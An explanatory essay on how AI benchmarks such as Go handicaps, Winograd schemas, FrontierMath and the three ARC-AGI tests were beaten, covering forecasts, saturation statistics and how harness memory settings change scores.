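A weaker Go player can place extra stones on the board before the game starts, and the number of stones roughly measures the gap between the players. In 1997 a program needed 25 stones to beat a professional. Another program won with nine in 2008, and another with four in 2012. Most of that later improvement came from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it.

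Progress then seemed to stop. In 2013 and 2014 the best programs still received a four-stone handicap against professionals. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of them, told *Wired* in 2014 that winning without a handicap might take another ten years, though he said he didn't like making predictions.

It took less than two. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo kept the tree search but added two neural networks. One suggested promising moves, having learned from about 30 million positions in human games, and the other estimated who was winning. Together they gave AlphaGo something like the quick sense of where to look that Dreyfus thought calculation lacked.

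AlphaGo's methods extended to more games than Deep Blue's did. By the end of 2017 its successor AlphaZero had taught itself Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. But all three games have exact rules and a clear winner, and even in Go, programs still had odd weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program stronger than any human player. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training an AI to exploit the program, and that a competent human opponent would have anticipated.

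### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque and his colleagues wanted a test that brute force couldn't solve. They named their questions, which appeared earlier as an example of a theory-based test, after Terry Winograd, who had published the original pair in the early 1970s:

- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.
- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence.

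In the first sentence "they" refers to the councilmen, and in the second it refers to the demonstrators. Only one word changes, so grammar doesn't help, and neither does a rule such as "choose the nearer noun". A reader has to know something about why councils refuse permits. Levesque proposed the schemas as an alternative to the Turing test because he thought a machine that answered them reliably would be showing what we would call thinking in a person.

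A contest in New York in 2016 offered $25,000 to any program that scored at least 90%. The first round used similar pronoun questions taken mostly from existing texts. Guessing would have scored about 45%, and the best entry scored 58%, so no program advanced to the round with real schemas.

By 2019 a language model called RoBERTa was scoring about 90% on the standard set of schemas, compared with 92% to 96% for people. It had been trained on a huge amount of text and then on *WinoGrande*, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems. Keisuke Sakaguchi and his colleagues, who built *WinoGrande*, asked whether models like this had acquired common sense or whether researchers were overestimating them. On *WinoGrande*'s test questions, which the team had filtered to remove statistical clues to the answers, RoBERTa scored 79% and people scored 94%.

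Two of Levesque's original co-authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, later helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The paper accepts that language models beat the test but denies that they had the common sense it was supposed to require. It concludes that the original argument from passing the test to having common sense was too strong.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when the leading models were already scoring near the maximum on older maths tests. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its problems, which were original and unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model can run Python code while it works and submits a short program that returns its answer. A computer checks the answer but not the reasoning.

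FrontierMath's problems originally came in three tiers, from very hard undergraduate questions to exploratory problems that a new doctoral student might meet. At launch, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. AI World quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's prediction that problems in the third tier would "resist AIs for several years".

In July 2025 Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 problems, most of them by professors and postdoctoral researchers. henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that each contributor did a few weeks of research and compressed the result into one question. The best model, o4-mini, scored 6.3% on this tier, and most of its rivals scored zero. Across all attempts, AI systems had solved only three of the problems, and had done so by making correct assumptions they hadn't justified. Epoch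 warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, expected AI to solve some within five or ten years and thought others might take another fifty.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the record on the fourth tier rose to 13% with GPT-5 Pro, then to 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro and 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. An earlier Anthropic model had scored below 10% at the start of the year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported a score of 97.6% for that model, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. One of those 40 was the last that no AI had solved. Its author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts but that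 Astra's solution was close to his own. On the three ordinary tiers combined, Fable 5 scored 87% in June.

Part of the jump from 38% to 88% came from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 12 of the 50 problems in the fourth tier and removed 7. If all 19 errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original tier. But the errors hardly change the result at launch, because three right answers out of the 31 sound problems would still have been only about 10%.

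OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, which is a reason to distrust its models' scores. Epoch AI withholds some problems from OpenAI to check whether this access inflates the scores. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems available to OpenAI and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it had, one would expect a higher success rate on those.

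In October 2025 Epoch also estimated how much of the first three tiers existing models could solve. It pooled more than a hundred runs by different systems, which together had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Repeating runs of the same model added very little. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 produced only one solution that no other run had found. Epoch's estimate of a ceiling below 70% may well have been right for the models of that month. But eight months later a new model scored 87% on the corrected problems, so even a careful measurement of current systems' limits was a poor guide to how long those limits would last.

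AI went on to solve major open problems in autumn 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof the next day.

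By then Epoch had a new test on which AI systems again scored near zero. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about problems that interested the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures for it from the hundreds still open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems $300 of computation per conjecture, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 (25%) had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single release of AI-generated proofs by OpenAI. The two percentages are not comparable, since the second includes larger budgets and any solutions by people, but the 3% score was not evidence that these conjectures would stay beyond AI's abilities for long.

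It also couldn't show that AI was worse than people at mathematics, because no person had solved any of the 68 either. Designers are running out of questions that experts can answer and AI can't. In a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham argued that a new reasoning test can't have all four of these features: it uses only text, it is quick to do, it is easy to mark, and experts do better than AI on it. The Erdős conjectures lack the last of these.

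### What happened to ordinary benchmarks

Chess, Go, Winograd schemas and FrontierMath are famous partly because AI beat them publicly. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) looked at a less selective group, the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to report how well their models reason. They counted a benchmark as solved once a model from any of the three companies had reached 80%. By that standard, AI had solved 27 of the 52.

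Most of the 25 unsolved benchmarks were new, with 15 (60%) dating from 2025 and 8 (32%) from 2024. Deveci and Ataman describe the other two, both involving video, as older than 2023, though their reference list dates one of them, EgoSchema, to 2023. They took this pattern as a sign that benchmarks saturate quickly, and expected models to pass many of the unsolved ones within a year or two.

That may be right, but the ages of unsolved tests are weak evidence for it, because researchers also publish more tests every year. The table uses a hypothetical example in which they publish 10 in the first year, 20 in the second, 40 in the third and 80 in the fourth. It compares a world in which AI never solves any of them with one in which it solves 30% of the remaining tests each year, starting the year after publication.

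| Year of test | Tests published | Share of unsolved tests if AI solves none | Share of unsolved tests if AI solves 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 20 | 13% | 8% |
| 3 | 40 | 27% | 23% |
| 4 | 80 | 53% | 66% |

Even if AI made no progress, more than half of the unsolved tests would be from the latest year, so that share doesn't show how quickly AI solves tests. Measuring that requires knowing what share of each year's tests AI has solved.

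In the published figures, ten of the unsolved benchmarks were from before 2025. Assuming all 27 solved ones were too, AI had solved at most 27 of 37 benchmarks from before 2025, or 73%. That is a lot, but less than the "nearly all" that Deveci and Ataman describe.

Companies also choose which benchmarks to report, which could bias the result in either direction. They have little reason to adopt a benchmark on which their models score zero, so the sample may be missing the hardest ones. Deveci and Ataman noticed that companies also tend to drop a benchmark when their models do well on it. A benchmark dropped at 78% would stay on the unsolved list even if every later model could pass it.

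The study of 60 language benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues, which found 29 of them highly saturated, has a related problem. Saturation, unlike stagnation, is supposed to require scores near a test's ceiling, but the index behind the count measures only how closely the top models are bunched together:

$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the uncertainty in the difference between them. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high. For a 400-question test, the index is 0.79 if the top five models score between 85% and 90%, and 0.81 if they score between 1% and 3%. A test can therefore count as highly saturated whether the top models answer most of its questions correctly or almost none.

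Akhtar and colleagues say that high values can occur at low scores, where they don't mean that AI has solved the task. So the result shows how often benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models, not that AI has solved all 29 tests.

Age made only a modest difference. The index was high for 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. The true trend may be stronger, because most benchmarks entered the study only if developers were still using them in several recent reports. That would leave out old tests that every model had beaten and developers had stopped using. Still, some old tests continue to separate the best models for years.

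### Forecasts and waiting times

Some tests lasted for decades. Chess took 39 years from Simon and Newell's prediction, and Go took nearly half a century from the first programs that could play a full game. The Turing test took even longer. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer could fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that questioners who talked to both a person and GPT-4.5 chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If we accept a disputed claim that a program passed in 2014, the test lasted 64 years, still longer than Turing expected.

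| Forecast | Expected wait | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: passing as human in a short conversation | about 50 years | 75 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: world chess champion | 10 years | 39 years |
| Hut, 1997: beating people at Go | 100 years or more | 19 years |
| Coulom, 2014: beating professionals at Go without a handicap | perhaps 10 years | under 2 years |
| Tao, 2024: third tier of FrontierMath | several years | 87% on the first three tiers after 19 months |
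| Epoch AI, 2025: hardest problems in FrontierMath's fourth tier | perhaps decades | 14 months |

The early forecasts were too optimistic and the later ones too pessimistic. Spending on AI has grown enormously, so AI may really have begun to solve tests sooner than experts expect. But the list is short and hand-picked, and people repeat bad predictions more often than good ones. Kurzweil's prediction was close, for example, but few people quote it. The table is therefore better evidence that experts can't tell from a test's difficulty how long it will last than that they always overestimate the time.

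The causes of delay differed too. By 1950, Claude Shannon had described how a computer could search for chess moves, so chess programmers mostly lacked fast enough hardware. Go needed a better way to judge positions. Larger language models trained on more text solved Winograd schemas, and FrontierMath scores rose steeply after developers built models that reason at length before answering. A score near zero doesn't show whether systems need faster hardware, larger models and more training text, or a new method.

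This record is consistent with the sceptics' view of human-level AI. Somebody who saw a chess program blunder in 1975 and concluded that human-level AI was more than ten years away was right, and would have been right to conclude the same from Go programs in 1997. Human-level AI still hasn't arrived in December 2026, so it was more than ten years away the whole time that the best humans could still beat programs at chess or Go. The record therefore covers only one side of the likelihood ratio, the failures that occur when human-level AI is far away.

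Earlier tests give reason not to treat a quick solution as proof that human-level AI is near. Language models went from failing the Winograd contest to near-human scores in three years, but human-level AI was more than ten years away at the start of that period.

None of these solutions brought the general intelligence that people thought the test required. The gap was widest for chess, where the winning machine could do nothing else. It is narrower for FrontierMath, because GPT-6 Astra is a general model that also writes software and operates a computer. That makes it closer than Deep Blue was to the program Hofstadter had in mind, but its abilities are still very uneven. In OpenAI's results, it scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*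 raises the possibility that AI could solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

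## The three ARC-AGI tests from 2019 to 2026

The ARC-AGI series comes closer than any other test to a repeated experiment. Three times since 2019, Chollet and later ARC Prize have released tasks that people could do and AI at the time could not. They also published what they thought the low scores meant, so their predictions can be compared with what happened. But three trials are few, and they aren't independent, because Chollet worked on all three tests and the same few companies set most of the later records.

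### Puzzles that take people 30 seconds

People take about 30 seconds on average to do each of the original grid puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles that ARC Prize keeps for official scores, and that between them they solved every puzzle.

The winning program in the 2020 contest scored about 20%. It tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. Most entrants used much the same method for the next three years. Language models did worse. In his post on OpenAI's o3, Chollet reported scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, after four years of larger models and more data.

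The record was 34% on 11 June 2024, when ARC Prize opened its million-dollar competition and announced that progress had stalled. According to ARC Prize's list of its own posts, the record had reached 39% by 21 June, and a team called MindsAI had passed 40% by 19 July. The entry that won first prize scored 53.5% using test-time training, the brief training on each new puzzle that Jack Cole's model had relied on. On 20 December, ARC Prize reported that o3 had scored 75.7%, at a cost it then estimated at roughly $20 a puzzle, and 87.5% with far more computation.

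The prize money and publicity may explain some of the gains in the contest, but they don't explain o3's results, because OpenAI built o3 for many tasks besides coloured-grid puzzles.

Later work showed that very small neural networks can solve some of the puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) gave its top paper award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Large language models have billions. Another prizewinning network had only 76,000 parameters and trained only on the puzzle it was solving, yet it scored 20%, about the same as the 2020 winner. These results support Chollet's view that AI did not lack size. But they also suggest that the large models lacked something quite small for a fair share of the puzzles.

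### Harder puzzles, solved sooner

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but a solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as before. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that at least two people solved.

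OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% that April. In the contest that ended in November, a team from NVIDIA won with 24.03%, at 20 cents a puzzle. Contest entries have to run on a small computing budget, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists as $50 for 120 puzzles.

Commercial systems could spend more. By 5 December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. The startup Poetiq had reached 54% at about $30 a puzzle with software that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. Without the software, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. Later that month, Poetiq scored 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That score was on the public puzzles, which developers can study in advance.

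IntuitionLabs reports scores of 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and 84.6% for a version of Gemini 3 Deep Think. By late July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, and 97.5% on the original test.

Yi-Chia Chen won the contest on 4 December 2026 with a score of 91.25%, using open-source AI and no internet connection, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the Austrian group that backed the entry. Four of the 3,543 teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize, which nobody had reached in the two previous contests.

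A year earlier, ARC Prize had judged that engineering was the main obstacle to solving these puzzles accurately, but that solving them efficiently still needed "science and ideas". Judging by the 2026 contest, the obstacle to efficiency seems to have lasted about a year. ARC Prize may still have been correct, because the winners may have had the new ideas that were needed, but as in 2024, a missing idea could be only months away.

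The first two tests together also help show whether an ability is growing slowly or not at all, which a single unsolved test can't show. A contest entry first scored above 50% on the 30-second puzzles in late 2024, and Poetiq passed 50% on the 300-second puzzles in December 2025. So the length of puzzle that AI could solve about half the time, measured by how long people take, grew tenfold in roughly a year. At METR's five-month doubling time for software tasks, it would have grown a little over fivefold.

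Two scores are weak evidence of a trend. Poetiq also spent far more per puzzle than the 2024 contestants could, and developers may have trained their models on ARC-like material. Still, AI was clearly getting better at this kind of puzzle quickly. Nobody could have seen that from the 3% score in April 2025, because there was no later score to compare it with.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a cell, but isn't told what any of these does or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". Quick reactions don't help, because the game waits for each move. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine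 what the player should have learned by then.

One of the public games, cd82, has a container, some paint and a small target picture in the top left corner. One control turns the container and another dips it. The player has to realize that the aim is to copy the target by turning the container the right way before each dip.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models did on this game in the spring. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one control turned the container, and by its sixth it had detected the paint. It never connected either observation with the target, and it scored zero. GPT-5.5 kept interpreting the game as one about the physics of sand.

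In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 moves despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The mistake happened not to matter on that level, but it did on the second, and the model never recovered.

To find games that people could manage, ARC Prize had 486 members of the public make 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The final test has 135 games, of which 25 are public. People who finished a game typically took about eight minutes. The designers also wanted each game to be new, so they judged two games too similar if one program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

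ARC Prize also tested early versions on AI. In a preview contest in summer 2025, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by trying as many moves as it could, which gave it more chances to win by luck. ARC Prize used the preview to guide the final design, and required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. This rule was a sensible way to exclude lucky wins, but it also made low scores at launch more likely.

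### From under 1% to 81% in eight months

The Decoder listed four scores at launch: 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok 4.20. ARC Prize then changed its human baseline, and its April paper gives slightly different figures, with Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring.

The scores began to rise on 1 June, when Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Later that month Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten before. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. By December Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 81.2%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

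The table shows scores under the foundation's standard conditions. The last column gives each score as odds, meaning the score divided by the difference between it and 100%.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.004 |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 0.004 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.085 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
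| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 4.3 |

The odds help show whether the sudden rise was only a floor effect. Under the item response formula, steady growth in ability would have multiplied the odds by the same factor every month.

The odds rose unevenly: about fourfold in the ten weeks to 1 June, 28-fold in the next eight weeks, and less than threefold in the three months after GPT-6 Astra. The test's scoring rule exaggerates early gains because it squares an AI's efficiency. Taking the square root of each score roughly corrects for this and reduces the 28-fold rise to about ninefold, which is still by far the fastest of the three periods. So the floor effect hid some early progress, but AI also improved at these games unusually quickly in June and July.

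Models can score higher with software that preserves their hidden reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with such software, and in December GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% with it, compared with 70.3% under standard conditions. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with the software and 49.8% under standard conditions.

The separate ARC-AGI-3 contest drew 4,923 teams and ended with a best score of 72.56%. Its $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed.

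It is harder to say when AI overtook people. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (July 2026) that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but its estimate fits better with the fact that people completed only 42% of their attempts at those games. The private games are harder for both people and AI. The best models therefore probably passed the average tester by early September, even without the special software.

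### Predictions and outcomes

ARC Prize and its founders were better at identifying what AI lacked than at judging how long it would go on lacking it.

| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining alone would not solve the original puzzles (Chollet, by 2024) | Correct so far |
| Progress towards AGI had stalled (June 2024) | The best score rose from 34% to 87.5% in six months |
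| AI would need many more actions than people, even in games it solved (before March 2026) | Wrong by September |
| Machines capable of efficient, paradigm-shifting innovation were "well outside our reach" (April 2026) | Disputed |
| If the trend continued, AI would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 (Alberto, July 2026) | 81.2% under standard conditions, 100% with special software |

The first prediction has held up well. *ARC-AGI-3* states that in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on the original puzzles if they had to answer without test-time reasoning. This was a significant prediction in 2024, when many people expected larger models to be enough. But the limits of one method imply a long wait only if developers keep relying on that method alone, and OpenAI was already working on another.

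ARC Prize's website later dropped the claim about a stall. By late 2025 its home page slogan was "AGI remains unsolved. New ideas still needed."

The foundation's third prediction, made before launch, was that even an AI that could finish a game would need to explore far more than a person. ARC-AGI-3 was built to measure this difference. ARC Prize reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, with its own developer's software, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Brute-force programs still waste moves, but leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

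This doesn't make Astra more intelligent than people on Chollet's definition. His formula also counts what a system knows beforehand, and Astra had trained on far more material than any tester could read in a lifetime. The run that scored 99.9% also cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the set's 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. But the foundation chose actions as its measure to compare the efficiency of people and machines fairly, and by that measure the gap closed in less than six months.

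Descriptions of what AI lacked went out of date just as quickly. In its spring analysis, ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5's output often contained the right idea but the model could not condense what it saw into a plan, while Opus 4.7 condensed what it saw into the wrong theory. By September, Astra was inventing a compact shorthand for each game, with notes on which part to lengthen or shorten and in what order. When another team's software let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze and added more programs when it met guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize had found a real weakness, but its examples of failure did not indicate that the weakness would last only a few months.

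The prediction about innovation is harder to judge. In December 2025 the foundation said that machines of that kind were "well within the realm of science fiction", and its April paper called them "well outside our reach". That autumn, OpenAI reported a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid with an outside force acting on it, and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. According to Faisal, ARC Prize thinks these results show that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once people have stated them formally, and that it does so with the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests.

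The distinction is reasonable, since proving a famous conjecture isn't the same as thinking of a new field of mathematics. But few people who read the April paper would have expected either proof by November. The wording is also so vague that someone could deny that almost any discovery was both efficient and paradigm-shifting. Unless somebody says in advance what would count, the prediction is of little use for judging how far away human-level AI is.

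Alberto's remark about the trend was partly a joke about how "the AI guys" make forecasts, but it came closer on timing than anything the foundation had published. Alberto had the advantage of writing after scores had begun to rise. The increases from 0.43% to 1.5% and then 7.8% gave some idea of the speed, which people writing at the March launch could not get from a handful of scores near zero.

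### Whether the tests found real turning points

ARC Prize can defend the series without defending every prediction it made. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said the earlier tests had "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs", from reasoning models to coding agents. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* goes further, calling the original test the only one at the time that precisely identified when leading AI systems began to reason about unfamiliar problems. It also links rising scores on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 to the success of coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex.

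The ARC-AGI tests did track something important. Language models had scored close to zero for years, and their scores jumped when OpenAI added test-time reasoning. A school maths benchmark on which models already scored 95% could not have shown such a change. ARC-AGI was probably not the only benchmark to show it, though, since FrontierMath scores also rose steeply once models began to reason at length.

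The claim that the test "predicted" the breakthrough is harder to defend, because scores rose only when the breakthrough arrived. Six months earlier, the foundation had taken the same test as evidence of a stall. The test is useful for detecting a breakthrough when it happens, but low scores don't show whether one will come soon.

The foundation also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It therefore wasn't changing its standard when it declined in September to describe GPT-6 Astra as AGI.

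*ARC-AGI-3* also says the official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense "how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence". A reader who used it that way would have thought AI was nowhere near that level in March and, depending on the software, most or all of the way there in September. ARC Prize did call Astra a step change. But if a score can go from almost zero to almost full marks without settling whether AGI is near, then neither low nor high scores are a good measure of how close it is.

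### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release a fourth test in the first quarter of 2027. In September it said it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and uses those improvements to make more. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will target what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that can't be solved with known ideas alone. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, also describe it as a test of open-ended innovation, and have sketched how they might extend their puzzle-solving program to attempt it.

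Such a test will be difficult to build in the same way as the others. A program can check whether a grid is correct or a game is over, but scoring an idea for originality is much harder. The human baseline will also be a problem, because the first three tests were persuasive partly because members of the public could do the tasks without training, and most people don't often invent something new on demand. AI may learn tasks that are small enough for ordinary people as quickly as it learned the games. If the tasks are instead big enough to count as the kind of innovation the foundation had in mind, most people will fail them too, and a low score for AI will no longer show that it lacks something ordinary people have.

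## Whether a low score reflects the AI or the test

A low score can result from how people run or mark a test, as well as from the AI's limits. GPT-6 Astra's best September scores on the same private ARC-AGI-3 games were 62.7% with one set of software around the model and 99.9% with another. Anyone drawing a conclusion about AI from such a test first has to decide which score reflects the AI's ability.

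### What the model gets to remember

A harness is the software that shows a model each new board, stores the history and carries out the model's moves. ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in how much information from earlier turns they pass to the model.

A model reasons privately before it replies. The Standard harness keeps the boards and the visible replies but discards the private reasoning after every move. According to OpenAI, it also drops the oldest turns once the history passes 175,000 characters. That limit leaves room for about 40 boards at most. The model can make up for this by writing notes to itself in its replies. The other harness, Provider Adapter, uses memory features built by the model's developer. It sends the private reasoning back with each request and replaces the old part of the history with a summary when the history gets too long.

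ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even at the level labelled "none". With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, so memory affected the scores more than reasoning effort did.

An experiment in *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) helps explain why. A small OpenAI model played 200 short episodes in which it needed a fact from many turns earlier that the harness had since dropped. Although the model's ability was the same throughout, it succeeded every time when it could look the fact up again and 7.5% of the time when it couldn't, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

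Lencevicius then took the gap on ARC-AGI-3 apart, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games:

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9% |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63% |
| Summarized | No | No | 36% |
| Summarized | No | Yes | 72% |

Summaries and notes together closed most of the gap without any private reasoning. These figures are shaky, though, because each comes from one counted run per game, Lencevicius chose games where the gap was already known to be large, and two runs of the same set-up on the same game scored 58% and 18%.

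ARC Prize reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

The foundation was stricter in April, when *ARC-AGI-3* said official scores would use no harness, because AGI shouldn't need "task-specific external handholding". In July, OpenAI showed that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a setup that kept the model's reasoning and summarized old turns. In response, Chollet ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5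 on ARC-AGI-3*.

That seems the right place to draw the line. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer than the Standard harness, since ARC Prize's human testers could remember what they had worked out a minute earlier. But scores from the two should not be compared directly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still an enormous improvement.

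### Whether the harness is doing the thinking

A score achieved with a harness can also reflect the intelligence of the people who built the harness. ARC Prize's main evidence for this worry comes from a harness built at Duke University, with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. The Decoder describes the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar, which would suggest that the harness only worked on games its designers had prepared it for.

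According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the harness's designers worked with three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and had no access to the rest of the public set. The 97.1% score came from a variant of a fourth game, tr87, on which Opus 4.6 had scored zero without the harness. The harness failed on a fifth game, bp35, so both the success and the failure came on games that were apparently new to the designers. In ARC Prize's human tests, bp35 was also harder to finish, with 2 of 14 players solving it compared with 6 of 12 for tr87. The result shows that a harness can greatly improve performance on one game and do nothing for another, but it is weak evidence that familiarity made the difference.

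Some of the same Duke researchers later tested a more general harness on all 25 public games (Fox, Wang and colleagues, *PRO-LONG*, 2026). The harness gave the model a complete log of its moves, the ability to search the log with code, and only about 30 lines of instructions. Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% and GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2%, compared with official scores of 0.50% and 0.43%. With ordinary coding tools and no log, GPT-5.5 still scored 24%. *Prime Agent* (2026) reports a rise from 30% to 95% with another general-purpose harness.

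None of these scores are official. The models could write and run programs, which the human testers couldn't, and the official scores come from private games. But a model that gets 42% with a log and a programming language has abilities that a score of 0.50% doesn't reflect. The March results measured what AI could do without tools or much memory, and anyone who read them as the limit of what AI could do was badly misled.

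The choice of model still matters a great deal. Claude Fable 5 reached 94.6% with the same harness, though Fox and colleagues allowed it four times as many moves.

### Errors of understanding

The best evidence that the low scores also reflected real weaknesses comes from records of the models' play. For its spring analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

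The most common failure was seeing what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cn04, Opus 4.7 discovered that it could rotate a shape and then place it. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, and mistook an irrelevant change in the top row of the board for progress.

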